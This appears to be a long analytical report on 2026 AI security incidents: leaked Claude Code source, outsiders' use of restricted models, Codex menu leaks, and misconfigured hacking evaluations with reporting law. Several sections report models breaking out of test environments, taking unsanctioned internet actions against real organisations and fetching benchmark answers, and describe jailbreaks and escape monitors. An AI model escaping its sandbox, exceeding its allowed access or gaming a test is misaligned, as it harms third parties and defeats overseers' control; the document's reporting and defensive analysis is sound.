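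There is little public evidence that this happened. The best documented flaws in Claude Code from this period came to light before the leak. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two serious vulnerabilities in how the tool handled settings supplied with a project. The security company Check Point found both without the leaked source and disclosed them in February. Anthropic had fixed them in versions released well before 2.1.88.

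Claw Times, citing SecurityWeek, wrote that the security company Adversa AI had found a critical vulnerability within days of the leak. But the catalogue number in the article belongs to one of the flaws Check Point had already disclosed, so the article seems to have confused two findings. The article is weak evidence that reading the code led to a new discovery, and it does not establish whether Anthropic fixed whatever Adversa found.

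Many rival coding agents are open source, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Mistral's Vibe, and independent tools such as OpenCode and OpenHands. This suggests that a coding agent can be reasonably safe even when attackers can read its code. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that plans to publish its code can prepare for scrutiny and invite people to report problems. Anthropic had no time to prepare, and the leaked files included comments written for colleagues. Companies also disagree about the value of openness. Google, for example, published the source of Gemini CLI but not of its successor, Antigravity CLI, which it announced in May.

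The leak probably saved attackers some effort, but only for a few months, because the program kept changing. By July Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, while the newest source available to Barbaste and colleagues was still the March snapshot. Someone studying that snapshot would have had to check whether each weakness still existed in the current version.

Customers could also learn from the code. Michael Bell, head of the security company Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that by default the tool collected device identifiers, email addresses and other data at startup, before the user typed anything. He said certain settings could extend this to full prompts and the contents of files. Businesses and government agencies could now ask Anthropic about these settings, though their existence does not mean the company used them on customers.

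### What researchers learned

Barbaste and colleagues wrote the most detailed academic study to use the code, comparing the source of eleven coding agents. They took Claude Code's from what they call a "circulated source snapshot". They write that their analysis and Claw-Code both draw on the March exposure, so this was the leaked version. An earlier study of thirteen open-source agents had left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source.

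The snapshot let the researchers check whether a leading commercial product made the same design choices as open tools. None of the eleven agents was built on a general-purpose agent framework, a ready-made library for connecting models to tools. They searched code with more direct methods, such as matching exact text, rather than with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Software companies had heavily promoted both frameworks and embeddings, so these findings are useful to people building agents.

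Claude Code's harness stood out for describing some of its many tools to the model only when they are needed, which leaves more of the context window for the user's work. Claude Code can also start helper agents that reuse text the model has already processed, which reduces the cost of running several at once.

The researchers compared April and July versions of other agents to see how they had changed. For Claude Code, they had only the leaked March source, so their July tables show that version and may be out of date.

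Nguyen and Nguyen relied on press accounts of the code's size and background agents, rather than the code itself, to argue that a commercial product built around AI agents can grow to hundreds of thousands of lines.

### The lasting harm to Anthropic

On the day of the leak, Axios predicted that it would not sink Anthropic, and that prediction has held up well. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* puts the company's annualised revenue in March at about $19 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but that was at least three months after the leak and could have many causes. These figures cover the whole company, so they cannot rule out a small loss of Claude Code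 customers.

Rivals' gains from the leak are harder to determine. Barbaste and colleagues found that between April and July, Codex adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, which let users run their own commands at set points in the agent's work. Codex also added a way to import Claude Code sessions and settings, and OpenHands added support for reading Claude Code's plugin format. Rivals did not need the leak for this, because Anthropic publishes instructions for users to write their own hooks and plugins. A competitor could have borrowed less visible ideas from the code, but outsiders would struggle to detect that in a closed product.

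The harness may also have been less valuable than its size suggests. Mini-SWE-Agent, an open research tool with a core of roughly 100 lines, reportedly solved at least 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude Code reportedly solved 72.7%. These results suggest that much of an agent's programming ability comes from the model, which Anthropic did not expose. They do not show that the smaller tool is better, because they came from different models and dates. Most of the additional code in commercial agents handles functions such as safety and the user interface.

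Some secrets did lose value. Trend Micro reports that the code contained a defence against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Claude Code could add descriptions of fake tools to its requests to mislead anyone collecting them as training data. Once competitors knew about the fake tools, they could try to filter them out. Anthropic can change the defence, but competitors will still know that it uses one.

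The political response was brief. On 2 April, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking about the leaks and changes to the company's safety policies. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), he warned that the United States would lose a national security advantage if someone replicated Claude. Nobody could replicate the model from its harness, though the concern was understandable. According to the Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, he later praised the company on a separate matter, after it responded to his concerns about confidentiality terms that restricted sharing information about software vulnerabilities.

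By August lawmakers were more worried about what Anthropic's models had done during security tests than about the exposed code. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published on 10 August, 22 House members asked 17 detailed questions about Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems, and none about the source code.

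## Unreleased and restricted models reached by outsiders, April to August 2026

In April 2026, outsiders used models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not made available to them. A private group had access for at least two weeks to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, showed some customers a menu of internal models, and several customers reported getting answers from GPT-5.5 shortly before its launch. People also learned the names of other models from program code, usage records and error messages, mostly without getting to use them.

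### The Discord group and Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners in addition to roughly 40 other organisations. Anthropic had reason to be cautious, because in testing the model had combined four browser flaws into one attack that broke out of the barriers meant to confine a web page. Engineers without security training had also asked it to look overnight for flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, and they had working attacks by morning.

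According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026), a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. The channel's members collect information about unreleased AI models. The users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that they had access.

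The group had guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic named earlier models. It also relied on the access of a member who worked for a contractor. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the contractor as a company that evaluates Anthropic's models.

The group said it acted out of curiosity. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks. But SiliconANGLE adds that members reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, so we can't infer much from their restraint about what they would have done if they had felt safe. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody else seems to have confirmed this.

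### Developer error and misuse

People misused access in this case, whereas any subscriber could reach o1 from an ordinary account during its exposure. The contractor's employee presumably had access for evaluating models, not for sharing them with a chat group. The other members kept using Mythos even though they knew Anthropic had restricted it. Someone who made the same guess without the contractor's access would probably not have reached the model.

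The guess still suggests a mistake by Anthropic or the contractor. If Anthropic had assigned Mythos to this employee, it would presumably have told them where to find it, so the system probably accepted an account that nobody had meant to clear for Mythos. Alternatively, Anthropic may have cleared everyone at the contractor, including staff who did not need the model, in which case the server was enforcing an access list that was too broad. It is not clear from the public reports which happened.

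The Next Web argued that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's, and called the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. The vendor shares the blame if it supervised its staff poorly. But a vendor with model access only sends requests, and the developer can decide which accounts the model answers, so it would have been easier for Anthropic to protect Mythos from a careless vendor than to improve the vendor's practices.

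### The outcome of Anthropic's investigation

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the group from journalists, although it may have noticed something earlier and not disclosed it. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 23 April in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access.

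The best available account of the outcome, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (28 April 2026), states that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other access-control concerns. Outsiders therefore had access to the model for at least 14 days and at most about three weeks.

The bulletin also gives the number of people as three, citing open sources. This figure is less certain, because the state agency does not vouch for the bulletin's accuracy and gives the wrong date for the model's release (14 April). Still, three would be consistent with the "handful" reported by Bloomberg.

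Anthropic does not seem to have published its findings. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, noted that it was unclear which vendor was involved. Anthropic also has not said whether its records confirm that the group stuck to harmless tasks. It could probably check, since it was supposed to be closely monitoring the model the group used. Without that confirmation, the group's own account is the only evidence that no member used Mythos to look for flaws in other people's software.

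### Access through partners

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A rough calculation supports him by showing how a small risk per person becomes a large one when enough people have access. If 2,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it with an unauthorized person, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The real probabilities are unknown.

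Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck thought Anthropic had also raised the risk each person posed. He told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos amounted to a challenge, like a hacking contest. It seems plausible that a group whose hobby was finding unreleased models saw it that way.

Anthropic could have reduced the risk by choosing fewer partners, because each one brings more people who might share their access. But then fewer defenders would have had a chance to fix software before attackers could get a similar model. Mozilla, for example, said in April that it had used the preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

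Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in early June, which would have about quadrupled the number of participants, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. One of the new participants was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. The White House ordered Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access over alleged ties to China. Anthropic complied at once and SK Telecom denied the ties, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom's parent group has large business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009.

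Anthropic had meant SK Telecom to have the model, so this was not an accidental exposure, and even a perfect access check would have let the company in. The government and Anthropic disagreed about which organisations should have access, and a developer that shares a dangerous model with 200 organisations has to expect such disputes.

Days later the US government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. One reported reason was that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a set of prompts that gets the model to ignore its safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised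 Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. That is hard to reconcile with the SK Telecom order, unless the spokesperson meant only the talks about the shutdown.

Lindner had gone further in April, arguing that if a random Discord group could get Mythos, China already had it. This does not follow, because the group depended on one contractor's access. A state could also recruit a contractor, but there is no public evidence that any state did.

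### The Codex model menu

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 22 April that an internal model menu had appeared a few hours earlier for some Codex users on Pro, a paid OpenAI plan. The menu listed GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several versions of glacier-alpha. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

#### Which models answered

Users reported that GPT-5.5 answered their requests. One developer wrote that it took three minutes to fix a problem that had held them up for four hours. Another had it design and program a web page. Others said it was faster than its predecessor and used fewer tokens. The reports are believable because GPT-5.5 was ready for customers a day later, but they are impressions from a few posts, and a name in a menu does not prove which model is behind it.

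Only the names of the other models seem to have leaked. No available account describes an answer from oai-2.1, arcanine or glacier-alpha. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* (2026) says that many developers experimented with "the models", which could mean all of them, but it drew on PiunikaWeb, whose examples all concern GPT-5.5.

#### How many users, and for how long

The newsletter Universe of AI claimed that GPT-5.5 had appeared as the default model for all users, free and paid, during a routine test. PiunikaWeb's narrower account is more likely to be right, because many more people would probably have noticed if every Codex user had a new default model. The two accounts could also describe different things, with GPT-5.5 visible to more people than the full list was.

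PiunikaWeb and Windows Report say that the menu disappeared quickly, but not how long it was visible. It must have been visible for at least a few minutes if one user got a three-minute answer. A claim that a routing error exposed the models for 47 minutes is unconfirmed, and no statement from OpenAI supports the duration or the cause.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained the menu. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to win over Anthropic customers who were angry that Anthropic had removed Claude Code from its Pro plan for some of them. He urged them to "come to the light side". When one promised to switch if OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 that Thursday, Altman replied with a salute emoji.

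Some users therefore suspected that OpenAI had shown the menu on purpose to build excitement. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence, and the menu's contents make this less likely. OpenAI could have advertised GPT-5.5 by showing only that model, but the menu also let competitors see models that OpenAI was not about to launch.

#### What the names gave away

The Taiwanese site KOCPC published a longer list with the menu's descriptions, several of which were jokes. One described arcanine, named after a Pokémon, as a frontier model with a legendary appetite for starchy food. Readers connected this with "Spud", the codename of an OpenAI model already mentioned in the press. "Heisenberg" was apparently a model for research in the life sciences, a field in which OpenAI also tests its models for dangerous abilities. If the list is accurate, competitors could learn from it that OpenAI was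 working on a specialised model in this area.

#### How a menu and a server can fail together

As with o1, customers could use GPT-5.5 only because OpenAI's servers accepted their requests. There are at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have mistakenly put some Pro accounts in the same group as its staff, in which case both the menu and the permission check would have treated these customers as employees. Or it may already have switched on GPT-5.5 for paying customers to prepare for the launch, relying on the menu to hide it until then. No one reported getting answers from the other models, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but few people had time to try them.

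新智元's *趁火打劫！GPT-5.6三大模型全曝，或定档7月7日* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a similar leak in July, when users found the identifiers of three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, in the code of the Codex app. OpenAI had so far released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group. One user posted a video of the new menu, which included a control for choosing between speed and quality, but the models did not work for that user because OpenAI's servers rejected the requests. The mistake in the app was much like the one in April, but the server check limited the exposure to the models' names and menu options.

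On 6 November, EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface 'gpt-6.2-astra' Identifier* (2026) reported that the identifier "gpt-6.2-astra" had appeared in Codex usage records. The article described a possible line-up that also included Sol models and a model for cybersecurity work, but called it unverified.

### Names revealed by error messages

Outsiders can also learn about a model when a request fails. In spring 2024, a strong and unfamiliar model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared among the anonymous test models on the comparison site Arena. People suspected it was OpenAI's, and Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, describes how an error message confirmed this. The site had exceeded its request limit and received error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests". The message included details of OpenAI's platform, which the site passed on to the visitor.

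OpenAI was testing the model deliberately, and the error message accidentally revealed only whose model it was. Arena could have prevented this by replacing developers' error messages with its own, such as "This model is busy". When the model returned under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt-chatbot", visitors could no longer choose it for a direct conversation and saw it only in random comparisons.

In August 2026, a response from Amazon Bedrock, which offers Amazon's cloud customers models from several developers, suggested that Anthropic was preparing Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic later released a model with that name.

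An error message can confirm a model's existence without containing any details about it, as long as the server replies differently to real and invented names. This happens when the server first looks up whether the model exists and only then checks whether the account may use it:

| Name in the request | Reply that gives information away | Uniform reply |
|---|---|---|
| A model the account may use | The model's answer | The model's answer |
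| A real model the account may not use | "Access denied" | "Model not available" |
| An invented name | "No such model" | "Model not available" |

Suppose a competitor wants to know whether a successor to Fable 5 is coming. It requests a nonsense name and gets "No such model", then tries likely names such as Fable 5.1, Fable 5.5 and Fable 6. If one returns "Access denied", the competitor learns that the model is registered on the server, even though the server correctly refused access. If the server gave the same reply to all these requests, the replies would not reveal which models were registered.

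Outsiders can guess the identifier of an unreleased model quickly when developers use predictable names, because there are only a few to try. A developer could add a random string to the identifier to prevent guessing, but this would not help if a menu or a piece of program code contained the whole identifier.

A reply of this kind is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company may register a name weeks before launch, use it for a test or never release the model. In some systems, "Access denied" may only mean that a customer is in the wrong country. The reply also reveals little once the developer has announced the model. The existence of Mythos Preview was public knowledge on 7 April, so uniform error messages could only have made its location harder to confirm.

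If a developer sends the same reply for a model that does not exist and one that is restricted, honest customers cannot tell whether they mistyped a name or lack permission. The developer can solve most of this problem by showing each customer a list of the models their account may use.

### Danger and length of access in the two April cases

Mythos Preview was the more dangerous of the two models, and outsiders had it for much longer. Anthropic's own engineers had got working attacks from it in a single night, and the Discord group had access for at least 14 nights. The Codex users had GPT-5.5 only briefly, just before it launched to everyone with a paid account. More people probably used GPT-5.5, but a few people could have done far more damage with a model like Mythos in two weeks than a larger group could with GPT-5.5 in a few minutes.

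The exposures differed in length partly because of publicity. Codex users posted screenshots on X, where OpenAI's staff could see them. The Discord group kept its access private and chose tasks that would not draw attention.

The Codex case could have been more serious if the other models on the menu had worked too. OpenAI had presumably finished the safeguards for GPT-5.5 in Codex by 22 April, but not those for its API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests. Willison (2026), in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was holding the model back from the API because "API deployments require different safeguards". If one model needs different safeguards in two products, an early version of glacier-alpha or a life-sciences model may have had few suitable for customers.

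### Checks on accounts, replies, menus and use

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. That is true of a rule that tells contractors not to share their access. But a server that checks every request against a list of accounts does not depend on anyone obeying a rule. Each model needs its own list, and the list has to name individual people, not a whole contractor or "environment". With such lists, permission to evaluate an older Claude model would not have given access to Mythos.

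An access list cannot stop someone on it from letting others in. To make this harder, Anthropic could require a physical security key at each login, accept requests for its most dangerous models only from registered computers, and let permissions expire when an evaluation ends. A determined contractor could still type in other people's questions, but a group could hardly use the model every day that way.

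Internal menus should not be part of the product that customers receive. OpenAI's servers could send each account only the names of the models it may use, so Codex would have no hidden names to show by mistake. The list and the permission check should not depend on the same label, such as "staff", because one wrong label would then defeat both. The test from an ordinary subscriber's account, which would have caught the o1 error, could also compare the menu with the public list of models.

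The developer should test error replies in a similar way. A script can use an outside account to request a real unreleased model and an invented one, then compare the text, error codes and response times, since a slower refusal may also reveal that a name is real. The developer should run the script on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own platform, because partners write their own error messages and a mistake by any one of them could reveal a name.

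Developers have to monitor who is using a model as well as what they ask. A system that searches only for cyberattacks would have missed a group that avoided them. Anthropic had about 50 partner organisations on the first day, so it could have had a person confirm each account's first use of Mythos with the user's employer. It could also have looked for accounts that several people seemed to be using, or for an evaluator whose requests had nothing to do with an evaluation. A developer can also set up a decoy with little effort by registering a plausible model name that no employee or customer has any reason to request, then investigating every account that requests it.

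## Set-up errors around internal models and the duty to report them, July to December 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. A testing company had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. The error exposed unrelated organisations to models still under evaluation, but it did not give the public access to the models, unlike the incidents in which outsiders gained access to o1 and Mythos Preview. Developers have few legal duties to report such errors. Under California and New York law, they would not have to report even the accidental publication of a model's weights unless it led to death, injury or enormous damage.

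### The open network at Irregular

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Developers turn off the filters that normally block hacking requests so they can see what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers.

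All four companies used test environments from Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known the machines were connected.

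Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the company unintentionally made internet access available. Irregular provides access on purpose in some tests, because real attackers use the internet. It also typically completes thousands of runs in two or three days. Irregular and its customer had probably made different assumptions about whether the affected tests were online, and nobody checked the machines. Irregular now plans to document the set-up of each test and agree it with the customer.

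Irregular made another mistake when it named a fictional company for the models to attack. Its engineers normally check that no real company or website uses the name, but this time they missed a little-known domain. Because the network was not closed, some models were able to attack the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

### Three months without detection

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a different incident on 21 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The open connection had therefore gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

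The incidents were rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular put its rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular argued that they are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, and because the models usually went wrong only after hundreds of steps.

This defence is reasonable for a test that is supposed to be online, but in an offline test any connection to an outside address is a sign of a fault, whatever the model is doing. A script that tried to open a public website from each test machine before the first run would have revealed the error in seconds. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

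### One issue or several

The four companies disclosed their cases over seven weeks:

| Developer | Models | How the developer learned | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not named | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
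| Google | A Gemini model | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | 18 September |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' cases were the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July. The developers' accounts support only part of this.

Anthropic reports the reverse order of events, in which it found the incidents itself and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's post is consistent with this, since it describes Irregular acting after working with a customer. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Irregular contacted it on 29 July. Meta's and Google's public statements do not make clear when the companies learned of the incidents.

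Irregular also traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". That fits OpenAI's case and Anthropic's most serious one, since in both the fictional company shared its name with a real domain. But Anthropic describes three scenarios and three affected organisations, and only one of the scenarios involved a shared name. All the cases required an open connection, so Irregular is probably right that they had a common cause, but the fault was not confined to one scenario.

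Constantin concludes that this was a failure of supplier management, rather than four laboratories independently losing control of their models. This conclusion is convincing but does not excuse the developers. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if they were its own responsibility. Anthropic's approach is better, because each developer had supplied a model with reduced safeguards and could have asked for proof that the test was offline. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

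At least one of the models, Anthropic's internal research model, was unreleased. Muse Spark 1.1 probably was too, because Constantin dates the incidents to May and SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta released the model in July. CyberScoop includes GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Irregular tested, but OpenAI's account names it only in connection with a separate British test.

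### Incidents with other causes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran the British test. It deliberately gave the models internet access to let them download tools, so the open network was not a set-up error. However, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a set-up error in some runs, where faulty instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the rule-breaking, though models also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

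Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs, starting on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Although AISI relied on general security monitoring, this worked far faster than the checks at Irregular and its customers. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day.

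On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. This incident does not seem to have begun with a set-up error either. OpenAI (2026) states that the test gave the models no direct internet access and that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the main model involved was an internal one that it never intended to release.

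OpenAI's staff missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team saw models reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the wider problem, and the tests resumed. A security alert prompted a full investigation only on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

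ComplexDiscovery describes a milder set-up error at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The company's test environment allowed access to too many sites, so its Kimi K3 model could fetch benchmark answers from GitHub.

Anthropic looked for further errors, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports several misconfigured test environments inside the company. Models had made use of them without compromising any outside system. During a month-long freeze that began in April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic had also flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including misconfiguration.

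Another error at Anthropic resembled the earlier exposures more closely, because it gave outsiders a model with fewer safeguards than the company intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that bioweapon filters were missing on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that this had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, since Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February safety report.

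### What the developers and testers changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its pre-release models until testers had agreed to new practices. Test environments must have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task is solvable. The instructions should prohibit internet access rather than state that it is unavailable, because a false statement can lead a model to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic has also built a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts or unexpected internet use, ends the task and alerts a person.

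Anthropic had started a large security effort in April. Fortune (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. But Anthropic acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. An outside tester can run an unreleased model on an open network even if the developer has secured its own.

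OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitor to run during training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees internet access and monitoring with outside testers. Irregular disabled the affected test and concluded that testers should check fictional names again before each run, because people keep registering new domains. AISI will require its staff to justify internet access for each test.

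Of these changes, checking the connection before every test most directly addresses the error at Irregular. Monitoring can still catch settings that change after the check and models that break out of a properly closed environment.

### What the reporting rules require

#### California and New York

California's law covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

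- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of model behaviour
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour

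If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four categories. The amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, starting when they determine that it has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has.

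The governor first signed a broader version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to Mondaq, it required a report of unauthorised access to weights if the event suggested the model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. The March 2026 amendments removed that duty.

#### The European Union

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety and security commitments. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The five-day category expressly includes exfiltration of model weights (moving them out of the developer's control),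 even if no one is hurt.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) explains that a report must include a timeline and a root cause analysis. Developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

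The code's summary does not mention accidental publication, but *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act states that developers' security measures should consider "accidental model leakage" as well as theft. A recital helps people interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

#### OpenAI's framework and the White House accord

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki and notes that the incident did not fit clearly into the EU code's categories. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks earlier and said nothing.

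OpenAI introduced its formal reporting framework in September. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases of model misbehaviour within six business days and those needing closer review within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, may take longer. Constantin (2026) adds in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that OpenAI gives affected organisations time to fix security flaws and often leaves the announcement to them.

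Companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported commitments do not require companies to disclose individual incidents, though the standards could add that requirement.

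### How the rules apply to accidental exposures

The table below applies each rule as if it had been in force and had covered the developer at the time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because their definitions are the same.

| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code | OpenAI's framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 opened through a web address | No: the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers and there was no known injury | Probably not: access was brief and caused no known serious harm | No: the mistake was in access control, not the model's behaviour | No known duty to report; an audit could examine access checks |
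| Claude Code source published | No: the package contained no weights and caused no known injury | Probably not: the code was for a harness, and no model escaped | No: it was a packaging error | No known duty to report; an audit could examine release checks |
| Outsiders' use of Mythos Preview | No: using a model is not access to its weights, and there was no known injury | Unclear: unauthorised use might be a serious cybersecurity breach, but no weights left | No: people misused access; the model did not act on its own | No known duty to report; an audit could examine contractors' access |
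| Closed weights published by mistake (hypothetical) | Only if death, injury or catastrophic harm follows | Probably yes, within five days: the effect is the same as exfiltration | No, unless a model's misbehaviour caused the publication | No known duty to report; an audit could examine controls on weights |

The EU code is the only one of these rules that would probably require a developer to promptly report weights it published by mistake. A developer would have a weak case for arguing that "exfiltration" means only theft, because outsiders would have the same files either way and Recital 115 treats accidental leakage as a security problem.

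Under SB 53, the developer's duty to report could begin long after the mistake. Suppose a company publishes closed weights in January and removes them the same day, but a criminal uses a copy in an attack that injures someone in June. The publication would become a critical safety incident only in June, so the 15-day reporting period could not start before then. The 24-hour rule would not apply earlier either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. The company would therefore not have to tell officials in January, when they could warn likely targets or ask websites to remove copies.

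A narrower definition spares regulators reports about minor errors, such as an employee opening a weights file without permission. But lawmakers could require a report whenever a frontier model's closed weights become available outside the company. This would create little paperwork, since no such case is known, and officials would learn of any exposure while they could still limit the damage.

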